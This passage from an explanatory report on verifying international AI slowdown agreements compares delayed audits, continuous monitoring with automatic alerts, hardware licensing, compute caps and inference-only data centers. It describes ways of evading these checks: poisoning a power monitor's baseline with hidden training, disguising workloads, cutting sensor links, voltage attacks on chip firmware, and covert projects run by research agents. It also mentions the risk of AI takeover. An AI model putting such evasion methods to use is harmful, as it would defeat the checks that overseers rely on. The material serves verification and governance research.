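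AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capability research, which settles many ambiguous cases in advance, though Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capability research and 19% for serving customers. Enforcing a cap on research computing would also require regular figures like these.

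Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. Each report would include the auditor's unresolved discrepancies, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research. The projects would be chosen at random, with the chance of selection proportional to the computing each one used. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear in financial disclosures or come under direct regulation, where a false statement carries real penalties. Chief executives would then have a reason to investigate their own staff before signing.

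Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% despite those incentives. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they are not very confident in any given detail.

If the 6% is a share of all computing, it would hardly affect the result of a rule that compares 64% with 20%. But at a company with 100,000 chips, it amounts to 6,000 chips, enough to run 750 experiments at once on eight chips each, which would be enough to test many useful ideas by the estimate Scher cites. The disclosures are also based on logs that the company itself writes, so a rival state would probably want to check them against hashes from its own taps and reruns of sampled jobs.

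### How many records to check

Both proposals rely on random samples. Suppose that a share *f* of the records comes from forbidden work. One randomly chosen record is innocent with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them are all innocent with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of drawing at least one violating record is therefore

**1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.**

For a share of 0.1% and 3,000 samples, this gives 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

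| Records checked | Chance of catching a 1% share | Chance of catching a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | more than 99.9% |

The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so three thousand samples work as well in a data center that handles a million requests a day as in one that handles a billion. Supporters therefore expect the method to stay cheap as data centers grow. By contrast, the 30 project descriptions in a two-week disclosure would give a 96% chance of catching a company that had mislabeled projects that used a tenth of its computing, but only a 26% chance if those projects had used a hundredth.

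The amount of computing that 0.1% represents depends on the size of the data center. With 100,000 chips, and records spread evenly over the computing, 0.1% is the work of 100 chips. An experiment that keeps eight chips busy is 0.008% of the total, and 3,000 samples would have only a 21% chance of catching it. Inspectors would need about 37,500 samples for a 95% chance.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognize every violating record they sample. A rerun can prove that an approved model wrote a certain piece of code, but inspectors still have to judge whether the code was a forbidden experiment or a customer's ordinary software. If they recognize only half of the violating records, the chance of catching violations that make up 0.1% of records falls from 95% to 78%.

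The same arithmetic applies to innocent faults. If one honest record in a thousand fails its check because of a glitch, an audit of 3,000 records will produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time. A violator could then blame every mismatch on faulty equipment. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical faults beforehand, and to agree on an investigation procedure that always attributes a mismatch to either error or malice.

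### How long discovery takes

The average delay before discovery follows from three quantities: the interval between audits τ, the probability *p* that a single audit catches the violation, and the time *a* that inspectors need to analyze the records. A violation that starts at a random moment waits half an interval, τ/2, for the first audit. If each audit catches it with probability *p*, it takes 1/*p* audits on average to find it. All but the last of these fail, and each failure adds a full interval, or τ(1/*p* − 1) in total. With the analysis time, the average delay is

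**τ/2 + τ(1/p − 1) + a.**

This assumes that the violation continues at the same scale and that each audit draws a fresh sample from the records made since the previous audit. The table is for a data center with 100,000 chips, with 3,000 samples per audit and five days of analysis.

| Chips used for forbidden work | Chance of discovery per audit | Average delay, audits every 30 days | Average delay, audits every 14 days |
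|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 20 days | 12 days |
| 100 | 95% | 22 days | 13 days |
| 8 | 21% | 131 days | 64 days |

Delayed audits catch larger violations sooner, which helps because a violator who wants fast results will usually need a lot of chips. But with monthly audits, the average delay before detection is at least 20 days and the worst case is 35, no matter how many records inspectors check.

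To find small violations sooner, inspectors have to check more records, and auditing more often does not help much by itself. With the two-week audits in the table, inspectors find the eight-chip project sooner mainly because they check more than twice as many records a year. If they kept the yearly number constant by drawing 1,400 records every two weeks, the average delay would still be about 130 days.

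The eight-chip project would probably not stay hidden for long by the standards of a treaty. Twelve monthly audits would have a 94% chance of catching it at least once. Supporters of delayed audit have this kind of figure in mind when they say that discovery is likely eventually.

### A penalty that does not depend on time

To explain why likely discovery should be enough, Cankaya borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary would like to cheat but badly wants to avoid exposure. It has no reason to cheat when

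**probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.**

Although an open attacker can try again after every failure, a covert attacker is exposed by its first mistake. If it runs the eight-chip project for a year, it has a 94% chance of being discovered, so a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter it. If it stops after a month, the penalty has to be almost five times the gain.

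The weakest assumption is that the penalty for a violation will be the same whenever inspectors discover it. The inequality has no term for time, and the audit cannot supply one. If a violator passes breakout on day 60 and inspectors find the evidence on day 131, other states may no longer be able to impose the penalty, even if detection was almost certain all along. Supporters can reply that a project with eight chips is unlikely to reach breakout in 60 days, and that one large enough to do so would have been discovered much earlier. That reply depends on how much agents can achieve with a given number of chips, and on whether the states that threatened a penalty would still be able and willing to impose it.

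## The case for continuous monitoring with automatic alerts

If agents can reach breakout before the next audit, only a signal sent during the violation leaves time to stop it. In the earlier example, the worst-case detection time was 35 days with monthly audits and one day with automatic alerts. At an acceleration multiplier of ten, a violator makes 50 weeks of ordinary progress in 35 days and ten days' worth in one day. Supporters of continuous monitoring can argue that nobody can rule out research this fast, and that an agreement built on monthly audits would fail if it happened.

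Early alerts also make cheating less attractive, because a violator gains little from a project that is stopped in its first week. They should be easier to confirm, too, because inspectors can examine a job while it is still running.

However, confirmation and response took another 35 days in the same example, or another 50 weeks of progress at a multiplier of ten. Some proposals would therefore also use the monitoring hardware to stop the chips.

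### From a reading to an alert

Monitoring starts with an instrument, such as circuitry in the AI chip, a tap on a cable or a sensor on the power supply. The instrument signs each reading with a secret key, so the recipient can tell which device sent it and whether anyone changed it on the way. Each reading also includes a new random number supplied by the recipient, so the owner can't resend old readings of permitted work. A monitor, which is a computer the verifier trusts, then compares the readings with the work the owner has declared for those chips. If the two disagree for long enough, the monitor automatically alerts a person on duty.

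*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the comparison and the alert rule on one Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the chip's power supply and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, either running a finished model or sitting idle. Software learned the pattern of current from these recordings, which included no examples of model training. It then scored the current in five-second windows, starting a new window every second, and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows didn't match the pattern.

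Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training among the permitted work, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used a small model, and nobody adapted the hiding methods to this monitor.

Such a monitor would catch only part of the violation by the company with two thousand agents. When the agents train small models on chips declared for customers, a power sensor should detect the training from the current within seconds. But when they read papers, plan experiments and write code, the chips are running a finished model, just as they do for customers, so the sensor would probably register this as permitted work. Catching it would require logs or the data itself, to establish who gave the agents their instructions and what they were working on.

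Determined owners would also disguise their training. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a detector that learned from labeled examples and told training apart from other work with 97% accuracy. A version hardened against evasion caught at least 99% of training under three of the four disguises tested. Kimpson reports that one disguise cut detection to between 48% and 88%, but adding a second test, which looks for the moment when a model's weights change, raised it to at least 98%.

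Instruments further from the chip are less intrusive but detect less. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls in the same rhythm. According to the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a meter outside the owner's control could detect this rhythm, and hiding it would be expensive. Other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the meter. An experiment on eight chips would presumably be undetectable in the power draw of a hundred thousand.

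The owner can also attack the monitor before it starts work. Kimpson's method relies on recordings of permitted work made on the owner's own chips. If inspectors leave out one kind of permitted work, false alarms will soon alert them to the mistake. When the recordings omitted idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. But an owner could secretly run some training while inspectors record the data that sets the alarm threshold. Adding 18 windows of training (about a minute and a half) to the 340 in that recording was enough to stop the monitor from detecting one method of hiding training, and it caused no extra alarms on permitted work. Testing the monitor with a known training job would not have exposed this attack, because the monitor still flagged undisguised training, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording itself.

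### Why silence has to count as an alert

An owner could defeat a monitor that reacted only to suspicious readings by unplugging the sensor. The monitor therefore also needs to raise an alert when reports are overdue. Suppose each device must send a signed report every minute, even when its chip is idle, and three missing reports trigger an alert. An owner who cuts the cable then gains only a few minutes of unobserved computing before someone is alerted.

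A loss of signal can also mean a damaged cable, a dead sensor or a chip that is off for repairs. Measuring power separately helps to distinguish these cases. If a rack of chips stops reporting but still draws full power, the chips are working unobserved. If the power has dropped as well, a shutdown is more likely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method, in which the verifier estimates the total computing the chips did and the owner has to account for nearly all of it with declared work.

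An agreement would also have to say what happens during an outage. It might give the owner a few hours to restore the signal or admit an inspector, and require the chips to stay off until the owner has done one or the other. Restoring the signal later does not recover the missing readings, as the IAEA found in Iran.

Missing-signal alerts could also strengthen a system designed for delayed audit. If hashes stopped arriving from the taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose, the verifier would know at once and could investigate the gap, leaving the contents of the traffic for a later audit.

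Automatic alerts require a live connection out of the data center, which owners have good reason to resist. Baker and colleagues point out that a monitoring device with an internet connection could leak secrets or receive a command to sabotage the chips. They suggest that inspectors could instead read the devices' logs on site, under the owner's supervision, as the IAEA does. But then inspectors wouldn't learn of a suspicious or missing reading until their next visit. A possible compromise is a one-way line that can carry only a few signed characters a minute, enough to send "normal" or "alert" but far too few to copy a model.

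### Hardware that reports and hardware that locks

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could either report violations or prevent them. In the design, called FlexHEG, a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a second, simpler processor that checks the data and instructions going in and out. In a system that only reports, this guarantee processor signs statements about the work, for example that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of computation. In a system that locks, it blocks the forbidden operation, so nobody has to notice the violation or decide how to respond.

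Automatic blocking suits numerical limits, such as a cap on the size of a training run. A processor could hardly determine whether a manager had properly reviewed an agent's experiment. For numerical limits, Petrie and colleagues propose an expiring license, a signed permission that must be renewed by a set date or the chip stops working. They regard it as the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely. An owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a command to stop, but blocking a license renewal would only shut the chip down.

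The length of the license then determines how long a violator can continue. Suppose an alert arrives one day after a violation starts, and the licensing authority refuses renewals until someone has explained it. If the chips renewed their licenses just before the alert, the violation ends at the latest on:

| License length | Last possible day of the violation |
|---|---|
| 90 days | day 91 |
| 30 days | day 31 |
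| 7 days | day 8 |
| 1 day | day 2 |

Without a lock, the same alert led to a response on day 36. Weekly licenses would therefore save four weeks, while 90-day licenses would be slower than the ordinary political response.

The gain comes from acting before anyone confirms a violation, so a faulty sensor could shut down an honest company. Whoever signs the licenses could also cripple a rival's AI industry by withholding them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a license might need signatures from several governments, or from just one of a group. The first makes it easier to stop a violator, and the second makes it harder to cut off an innocent country. They also suggest letting chips with expired licenses continue a basic set of safe uses. That would help less here, because a chip that can still run approved models for customers can probably also run them as research agents.

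Baker and colleagues describe a milder version, in which the owner's designated chips issue the licenses and the verifier watches all communication with them. The verifier would know which chips were in use but could not switch any off.

Petrie and colleagues also propose binding commitments, which an owner accepts voluntarily and cannot cancel before they expire. If the parties agree to renew each commitment 60 days early and one fails to do so, the others have 60 days' warning while the old rule still holds, before any violation has begun.

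Locking chips requires stronger hardware than reporting does. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains that an enclosure that shows signs of tampering is sufficient for reporting, since inspectors will find the damage. But a government that has decided to break the agreement openly doesn't care about leaving evidence, so in that case the enclosure must disable the chip before anyone can get past it.

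Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build these features into the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make older ones obsolete for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Retrofitting would be quicker. One option is to replace the network card through which a server exchanges data with the rest of the data center, but an attacker could detach a card more easily than circuitry inside the chip. Changing the chip's built-in software could be quicker still, and might make existing chips require regular authorization, but attackers can sometimes defeat such software by disturbing the chip's voltage at the instant it checks a signature.

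### Chips, cables and power sensors compared

Baker and colleagues compare three technical layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own inside known data centers. The delays in the table are rough inferences from how each layer works and, for sensors, from Kimpson's test.

| Source of the readings | How soon an alert could come | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chip | As often as the chip reports, perhaps every few minutes | Some features exist but have known weaknesses; new ones would take years |
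| Taps between chips or servers | Almost at once if traffic stops; later if someone has to interpret the data | Devices might take months; the analysis is an unsolved problem |
| Power and other physical sensors | Seconds, on a single chip | Can be added to existing chips; untested across a whole data center |

Features built into a chip give the fullest picture of what the chip is computing. But they are hard to secure, because designers build AI chips for speed and the owner keeps them in its own building. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Fixing a hardware flaw could mean replacing millions of chips.

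Taps inside a data center must handle much more data than taps on its outside connections. Baker and colleagues calculate that one tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the devices would have to take samples or analyze the data as it passed. Nobody has worked out how to confirm from such data that the chips did only the declared work.

Sensors avoid both problems but are imprecise. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to catch violations that use thousands of chips for months, and warn that smaller violations could go undetected within the margin of error. Keeping that margin small might require one sensor per chip. Many experiments in automated AI research would fall far below the scale these layers were designed for.

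*Verification for International AI Governance* is more hopeful about purpose-built devices outside the chip. It estimates that states might design, build and install them in as little as several months of focused effort, compared with several years for new features inside the chip. This is partly because simple devices don't need the most advanced factories and both sides can inspect them. But it concludes that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, and that the networking hardware still needs research. It also treats the delay between an activity and its verification as negotiable, since a delay can ease states' security concerns. A state might therefore insist on a delay even if the instruments could report instantly.

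### Inspectors who stay in the building

People can also monitor continuously, starting with the systems that companies already have. Under AI Frontiers' proposal for "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to internal messages, code and records of computer use. They could question staff and examine hardware but could not operate anything. AI agents would search the records for possible violations and report any they find to the inspectors.

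These inspectors could catch what a power sensor misses by reading the instructions given to the two thousand agents and asking the person responsible what the agents were for. If software searched the records as they arrived, the first sign of a violation might reach an inspector within hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now but says it takes too much labor to be continuous. Whole-lab inspection would avoid this problem by keeping inspectors on site and having software do most of the reading.

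One objection is that inspectors would learn a rival's most valuable secrets. AI Frontiers argues that companies guard these secrets so poorly that a determined government can steal them anyway. This is probably true of many research ideas, which spread as employees change jobs. But a government that suspects a rival of stealing some of its secrets may still refuse to hand over the rest, especially if its military uses the same models.

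Inspectors would also depend on records the company produces and on employees who might reveal a violation. Baker and colleagues note that automation could shrink the number of employees who know enough to reveal one. If a company ran its research with two thousand agents and a handful of loyal managers, inspectors would have few people to interview.

Two companies have already accepted a limited form of resident oversight. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, in October 2026 the company gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR,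 Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements show that outsiders can work inside a leading AI company, but they are voluntary and involve no foreign government. An evaluator may notice a problem on the day it occurs, but another state learns of it only when the evaluator reports it. If publication takes a month, that state learns of the problem at least a month after it occurs. A treaty would need resident inspectors to report directly to the other parties, an arrangement neither company has offered.

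### What engineers have built so far

By late 2026, engineers had tested several parts of the alert system separately. Kimpson's monitor worked on one chip. The engineering firm Amodo was building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a single rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing was running a test site with racks of H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes. This evidence is valuable because most published tests use evasion methods chosen by the monitor's builders.

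Researchers have made the most progress on proving which model a chip is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes this as achievable with current methods. Such proof would let an inspector confirm that an inference-only data center was running approved models, but not what the models were doing. One participant presented a working prototype that reruns a model's computation and gets the same output despite the usual rounding differences. Confidential computing, in which a chip encrypts its work and signs a statement of the software it has loaded, was typically not yet practical for running or training the largest models. Mathematical proofs that a computation took place as claimed were still too slow for live use on leading models, although they had come closer to the necessary speed in the previous two years.

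The workshop account concludes that many of these methods are not ready for large-scale use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a similar judgment by Brundage and colleagues about the most demanding level of AI auditing, which includes continuous monitoring to detect active deception.

If states wanted real-time checks before the monitoring instruments were ready, they would have to use blunter methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two for cases where nobody trusts the monitoring of chips. States could give each other full visibility into the work on their chips, which is close to whole-lab inspection. Or they could disconnect the chips and let rival inspectors check that the power is off. This is easy to confirm, but the owner loses all the income from serving customers with those chips.

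## The case for limiting how fast a violation can pay off

In the earlier example, neither monthly audits nor automatic alerts could stop a violator who reached breakout in 30 days. The third position is to keep the same checks and slow the violator down. If a limit cut the violator's speed to 40% of its original level, the same project would take 75 days. Monthly audits, which led to a response within 70 days, would then be fast enough.

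A limit on how fast a violation can pay off works only if it still holds after the violation begins. Iran, for example, would have needed weeks to reinstall its stored centrifuges. But a company that has only promised to use its chips for customers can break that promise overnight. Some proposed AI limits are promises like this, while others change the hardware in ways that take time to undo.

### A cap on research computing

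Dean and Larsen would cap the share of a company's computing power that goes to capability research. The cap would cover experiments, data generation, training and the internal agents that help with any of these. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI keeps improving AI, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable agreement.

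The length of the delay depends on how much research slows when it has less computing, and on how close the explosion already is. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

**labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45.**

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company spends 64% of its computing on capability research, so a 15% cap would leave it with about 23.4% of the computing it had used for that research. If labor stayed the same, progress would continue at 0.234^0.45, or about 52%, of its former speed. But agents also count as labor, and they run on the capped chips. If agents did all the work and their number shrank in proportion to the computing, progress would fall to about 23% of its former speed.

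Suppose that the explosion would otherwise come after a time T, and that the cap makes progress k times slower. The delay is then

**T × (k − 1).**

At 52% of the former speed, k is about 1.9, and a one-year delay implies that without the cap, the explosion would have come about 13 months after the cap began. At 23%, k is about 4.3, and the explosion would have been less than four months away. If it were three years away without the cap, the same cap could delay it by three to ten years. This rough estimate leaves out growth in the company's total computing, which would raise the capped amount every year.

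A company that complies with the cap makes less progress, so it would start any later violation from a less advanced position. But it still has the other 85% of its chips. If it moved them all to research the day after an audit, it would have almost seven times as much research computing as the cap allowed. A cap therefore slows progress under the agreement more than it slows a violation. In *Plan A*, a list of open research questions, Larsen (2026) credits Tom Davidson with the term "dry tinder" for computing power that an agreement keeps out of research but that could quickly return to it.

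*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Dean and Larsen belong to, instead proposes minimums for other uses of computing. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. They would have to publish the safety research's code and results, with some exceptions, so they would gain little by disguising capability research as safety research.

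### Holding new models back from research

Under another proposal from the AI Futures Project, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could work on AI research. This would prevent a company from putting a new model to work on its successor immediately, so self-improvement could go through at most four rounds in three years, however fast the agents worked.

The group's modeling suggests that this rule would slow progress less than the minimums at first and more once models are highly capable. That timing is an advantage, because the group expects the risks to be greatest late in an intelligence explosion. The rule should also be easier for skeptics to accept, since it would place little burden on them if research never accelerated much.

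In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) judge caps to be about as good as delays or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a delay has more effect in the long run.

A delay is also easy to break, because the newest model already exists and its owner can start using it for research within hours. Inspectors would have to establish which model did a given piece of research. Lifland points out that they would also need an account of all the company's computing.

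### Data centers that can only run finished models

Limits built into the hardware are harder to reverse. Chips that train a large model together exchange far more data than copies of a finished model, which mostly exchange text. Inspectors could therefore have the cables between server racks changed from ones that carry about 400 gigabytes a second to ones that carry 100 megabytes a second. A violator who wanted to train a large model in the usual way would first have to rewire the building.

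*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (Clymer, April 2026) concludes that slower connections alone would barely slow training. Much of modern training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Attempting tasks is inference, so an inference-only data center could do that part while a small secret site did the rest. Clymer assumes that a state might hide 5% of its computing power. Intelligence agencies' past counts of hidden military equipment had a median error of about 15%, so a hidden 5% would be hard to rule out.

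Clymer lists three stronger measures and thinks that any one of them would probably make training impractical with current methods.

| Measure | What it would prevent | Could states do it with a year's preparation? |
|---|---|---|
| Match more than 95% of the computing or memory to declared work | Running much undeclared work beside the declared work | Probably, but nobody has shown a robust version |
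| Rerun sampled outputs so exactly that less than 0.01% of the traffic could hide anything else | Getting the results of undeclared work out | Probably, though perhaps not with enough precision |
| Wipe the chips' memory every few minutes | Keeping an undeclared model on the chips | Perhaps not |

In a memory wipe, the chips fill their memory with random data, and the verifier checks samples to confirm that almost nothing else is left. The owner then reloads the approved model through a fast channel that accepts only approved models. Any other model would have to use a channel limited to about 100 kilobytes a second, so even a small three-gigabyte model would take more than eight hours to load. A wipe every few minutes would erase it long before it finished loading.

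The wipe must cover more than 99.99% of the memory. In an early test by Amodo, verifiably wiping one rack took about 24 hours and apparently missed more than 100 terabytes. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might cut the time to about 43 minutes, which is still too long. In a later note, Clymer was more hopeful about the other two measures and expected prototypes of some measures within months.

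Clymer guesses that, if AI is not already speeding up research, developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that worked despite one of these measures. Governments could use that year to build better security into chips. Clymer warns that "all bets are off" if an agreement begins during an intelligence explosion. Agents might quickly find training methods that need little communication. They might also improve AI by training thousands of small models, each on a single rack, and sharing only the results. Clymer thinks the limits could still cause a major slowdown, but sees no way to know in advance. Inspectors who relied on the limits to make slow audits sufficient would therefore be least able to count on them when research was fastest.

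Powering chips down avoids this uncertainty, because a chip without power can do no research. The AI Futures Project expects that countries that reached an agreement without preparing for it might each have to shut down most of their AI chips. This would delay any prohibited research on those chips by as long as the owner needs to restart them, which could be minutes if inspectors only switched them off and weeks if they removed cables and power equipment. Inspectors who watched the equipment would also see a restart begin.

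### Plan A and the size of a covert project

None of these limits applies to chips that inspectors do not know about. A covert project's breakout time depends on how much hardware it has hidden. *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), bases much of its case on this point. The scenario, published in July, describes Plan A, a policy under which the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans in every way, from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend the plan, but they put the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

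In the scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029 and convert declared data centers to inference-only use. The chips may run only approved models and code. Inspectors rerun samples of the output, with slow connections and memory wipes as a backup in case the reruns miss something. Companies also publish all their AI research, and each side can threaten to destroy the other's computing hardware.

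The authors count hardware in H100-equivalents, which measure any AI chip against Nvidia's H100. They assume that a covert project has about 500,000 of them and that the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, with roughly half of those used for AI research. The covert project would then have 0.25% of the world's total, or the equivalent of 0.5% of the computing used for AI research. Because AI progress depends heavily on computing, they expect the project to advance very slowly.

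Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how slowly the hidden project would move. With the same labor as the rest of the world, it would move at about 9% of the speed of declared research. If all its labor came from agents on the hidden chips, it would move at 0.5%. At those speeds, it would need between 11 and 200 years to make one year's worth of ordinary progress. The formula is unlikely to be accurate for such a large difference in computing power, but even if the project moved several times faster, spies and whistleblowers would have years to find it.

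The amount of hidden hardware is also uncertain. The team's median estimate of what China could secretly divert, if it began a year before the deal, is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the figure in the scenario. The 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing. Larsen writes that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. Clymer's 5% is closer to this range than it looks, because it is a share of one country's computing. A country with a fifth of the world's chips that hid 5% of them would be hiding 1% of the world total.

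One drawback of public research is that covert projects can read it too. The authors reply that Plan A heavily limits progress in algorithms and lets AI improve mainly through additional hardware, which doesn't leak. They also worry much more about covert projects if the deal begins late. In the scenario, it takes effect about a year before AI can fully automate coding.

### The stricter draft from MIRI

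*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop the advance instead of slowing it. Its four lead authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and published the draft in November.

| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reach superintelligence slowly, in 2040 | Prevent it until it is safe, potentially for decades |
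| New training | Continues slowly under agreed rules | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; needs approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| AI research | Public | Banned if it advances toward superintelligence or weakens verification |

The upper threshold is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much computation. The draft also bans any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

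Together, these limits would make a large secret training run slow. If each chip sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A state with a hundred such sites could go much faster if it linked them, so the draft also calls for locating existing chips and tracking new ones from the factory.

Sixteen chips would still be enough for many useful experiments. Scher takes the eight-chip estimate from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Barnett catalogs 36 algorithmic innovations and doubts that caps on computing would be enough on their own. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban the research itself and verify the ban through interviews and whistleblowers. A few people with a small amount of hardware could break such a ban, so it would be much harder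 to check than a limit on chips.

### Better algorithms, permitted agents and lost benefits

Any limit on hardware weakens as algorithms improve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 each year. At that rate, a training run at MIRI's upper threshold could achieve in two years what takes a run 12 times larger today. A covert project with one two-hundredth of the world's research computing would match the starting capacity of all declared research in a little over four years.

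MIRI's draft addresses this by banning the research that produces better algorithms and allowing the parties to change the thresholds later. Plan A would instead steer companies toward improvements that are hard to copy, such as large libraries of training tasks. In Barnett's catalog, the computing needed for the more demanding innovations doubled each year, which gives both plans some support. If that continues, small projects will have trouble developing the most demanding new ideas themselves, though they could still use published ones.

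Forecasts differ on how much a limit on hardware would achieve. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* projects that if computing grows more slowly, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Its model rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. In Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), such an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations with computing and human labor held fixed. The four-year estimate is therefore unreliable for a software-driven explosion, the case in which slow audits would be most dangerous.

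Permitted inference is another loophole. The two thousand agents from the earlier example could do much of their research in an inference-only data center with an approved model. They could also produce training data for a secret site. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies from training on data from their customers' use of AI or buying AI-generated data from others. Its nine-month rule would keep the newest models out of research. These rules would reduce the need for fast checks, but inspectors would still have to read the agents' records.

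The limits also have a downside even if nobody cheats. Under the 20% version of Dean and Larsen's cap, customers' share of computing rises from 19% to 51%, so a company could earn more from its existing models, but customers would wait longer for better ones. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, weighs these effects in an economic model. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving computing from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51%. Taking computing from capability research as well lowers it by less than one further percentage point, even under the best rule tested.

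That result counts against caps as a way to pay for safety research. It is weaker evidence about long delays, because Gan sets a deadline for every advance in capability and limits how much service customers may lose. Plan A and the MIRI draft would allow delays of a decade or more.

Leicht (2026) objects in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that a country might halt AI progress and later resume it in a worse position. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, forgo useful technology, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A government that thinks the chance is far smaller has little reason to agree, and may prefer to pay for faster checks.

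## How much could automated research achieve before an audit?

Whether faster checks are worthwhile depends first on how much progress a violator could make before a slower check. A simple estimate of that progress, in weeks of ordinary progress, is the number of weeks the violation goes undetected times the acceleration multiplier.

| Time undetected | Progress at 2× | Progress at 10× | Progress at 30× |
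|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 weeks | 10 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 40 weeks | 120 weeks |
| 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 130 weeks | 390 weeks |

Anthropic's models give a sense of how much could change in 120 weeks. The company reports that its best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that its successor two years later could complete tasks that take 12 hours.

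The table gives too low a figure if the agents speed up their own work during the violation. For a multiplier that starts at m and doubles every d weeks, the progress after t weeks is

**m × (d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1).**

Suppose, for illustration, that the research speedup starts at two and doubles every four weeks. Four undetected weeks would then yield 11.5 weeks of progress, compared with 8 if the speedup stayed at two, and thirteen would yield 98 instead of 26. Assuming a constant speedup therefore causes a modest error for a monthly audit and a very large one for a quarterly audit.

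### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of a real multiplier is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

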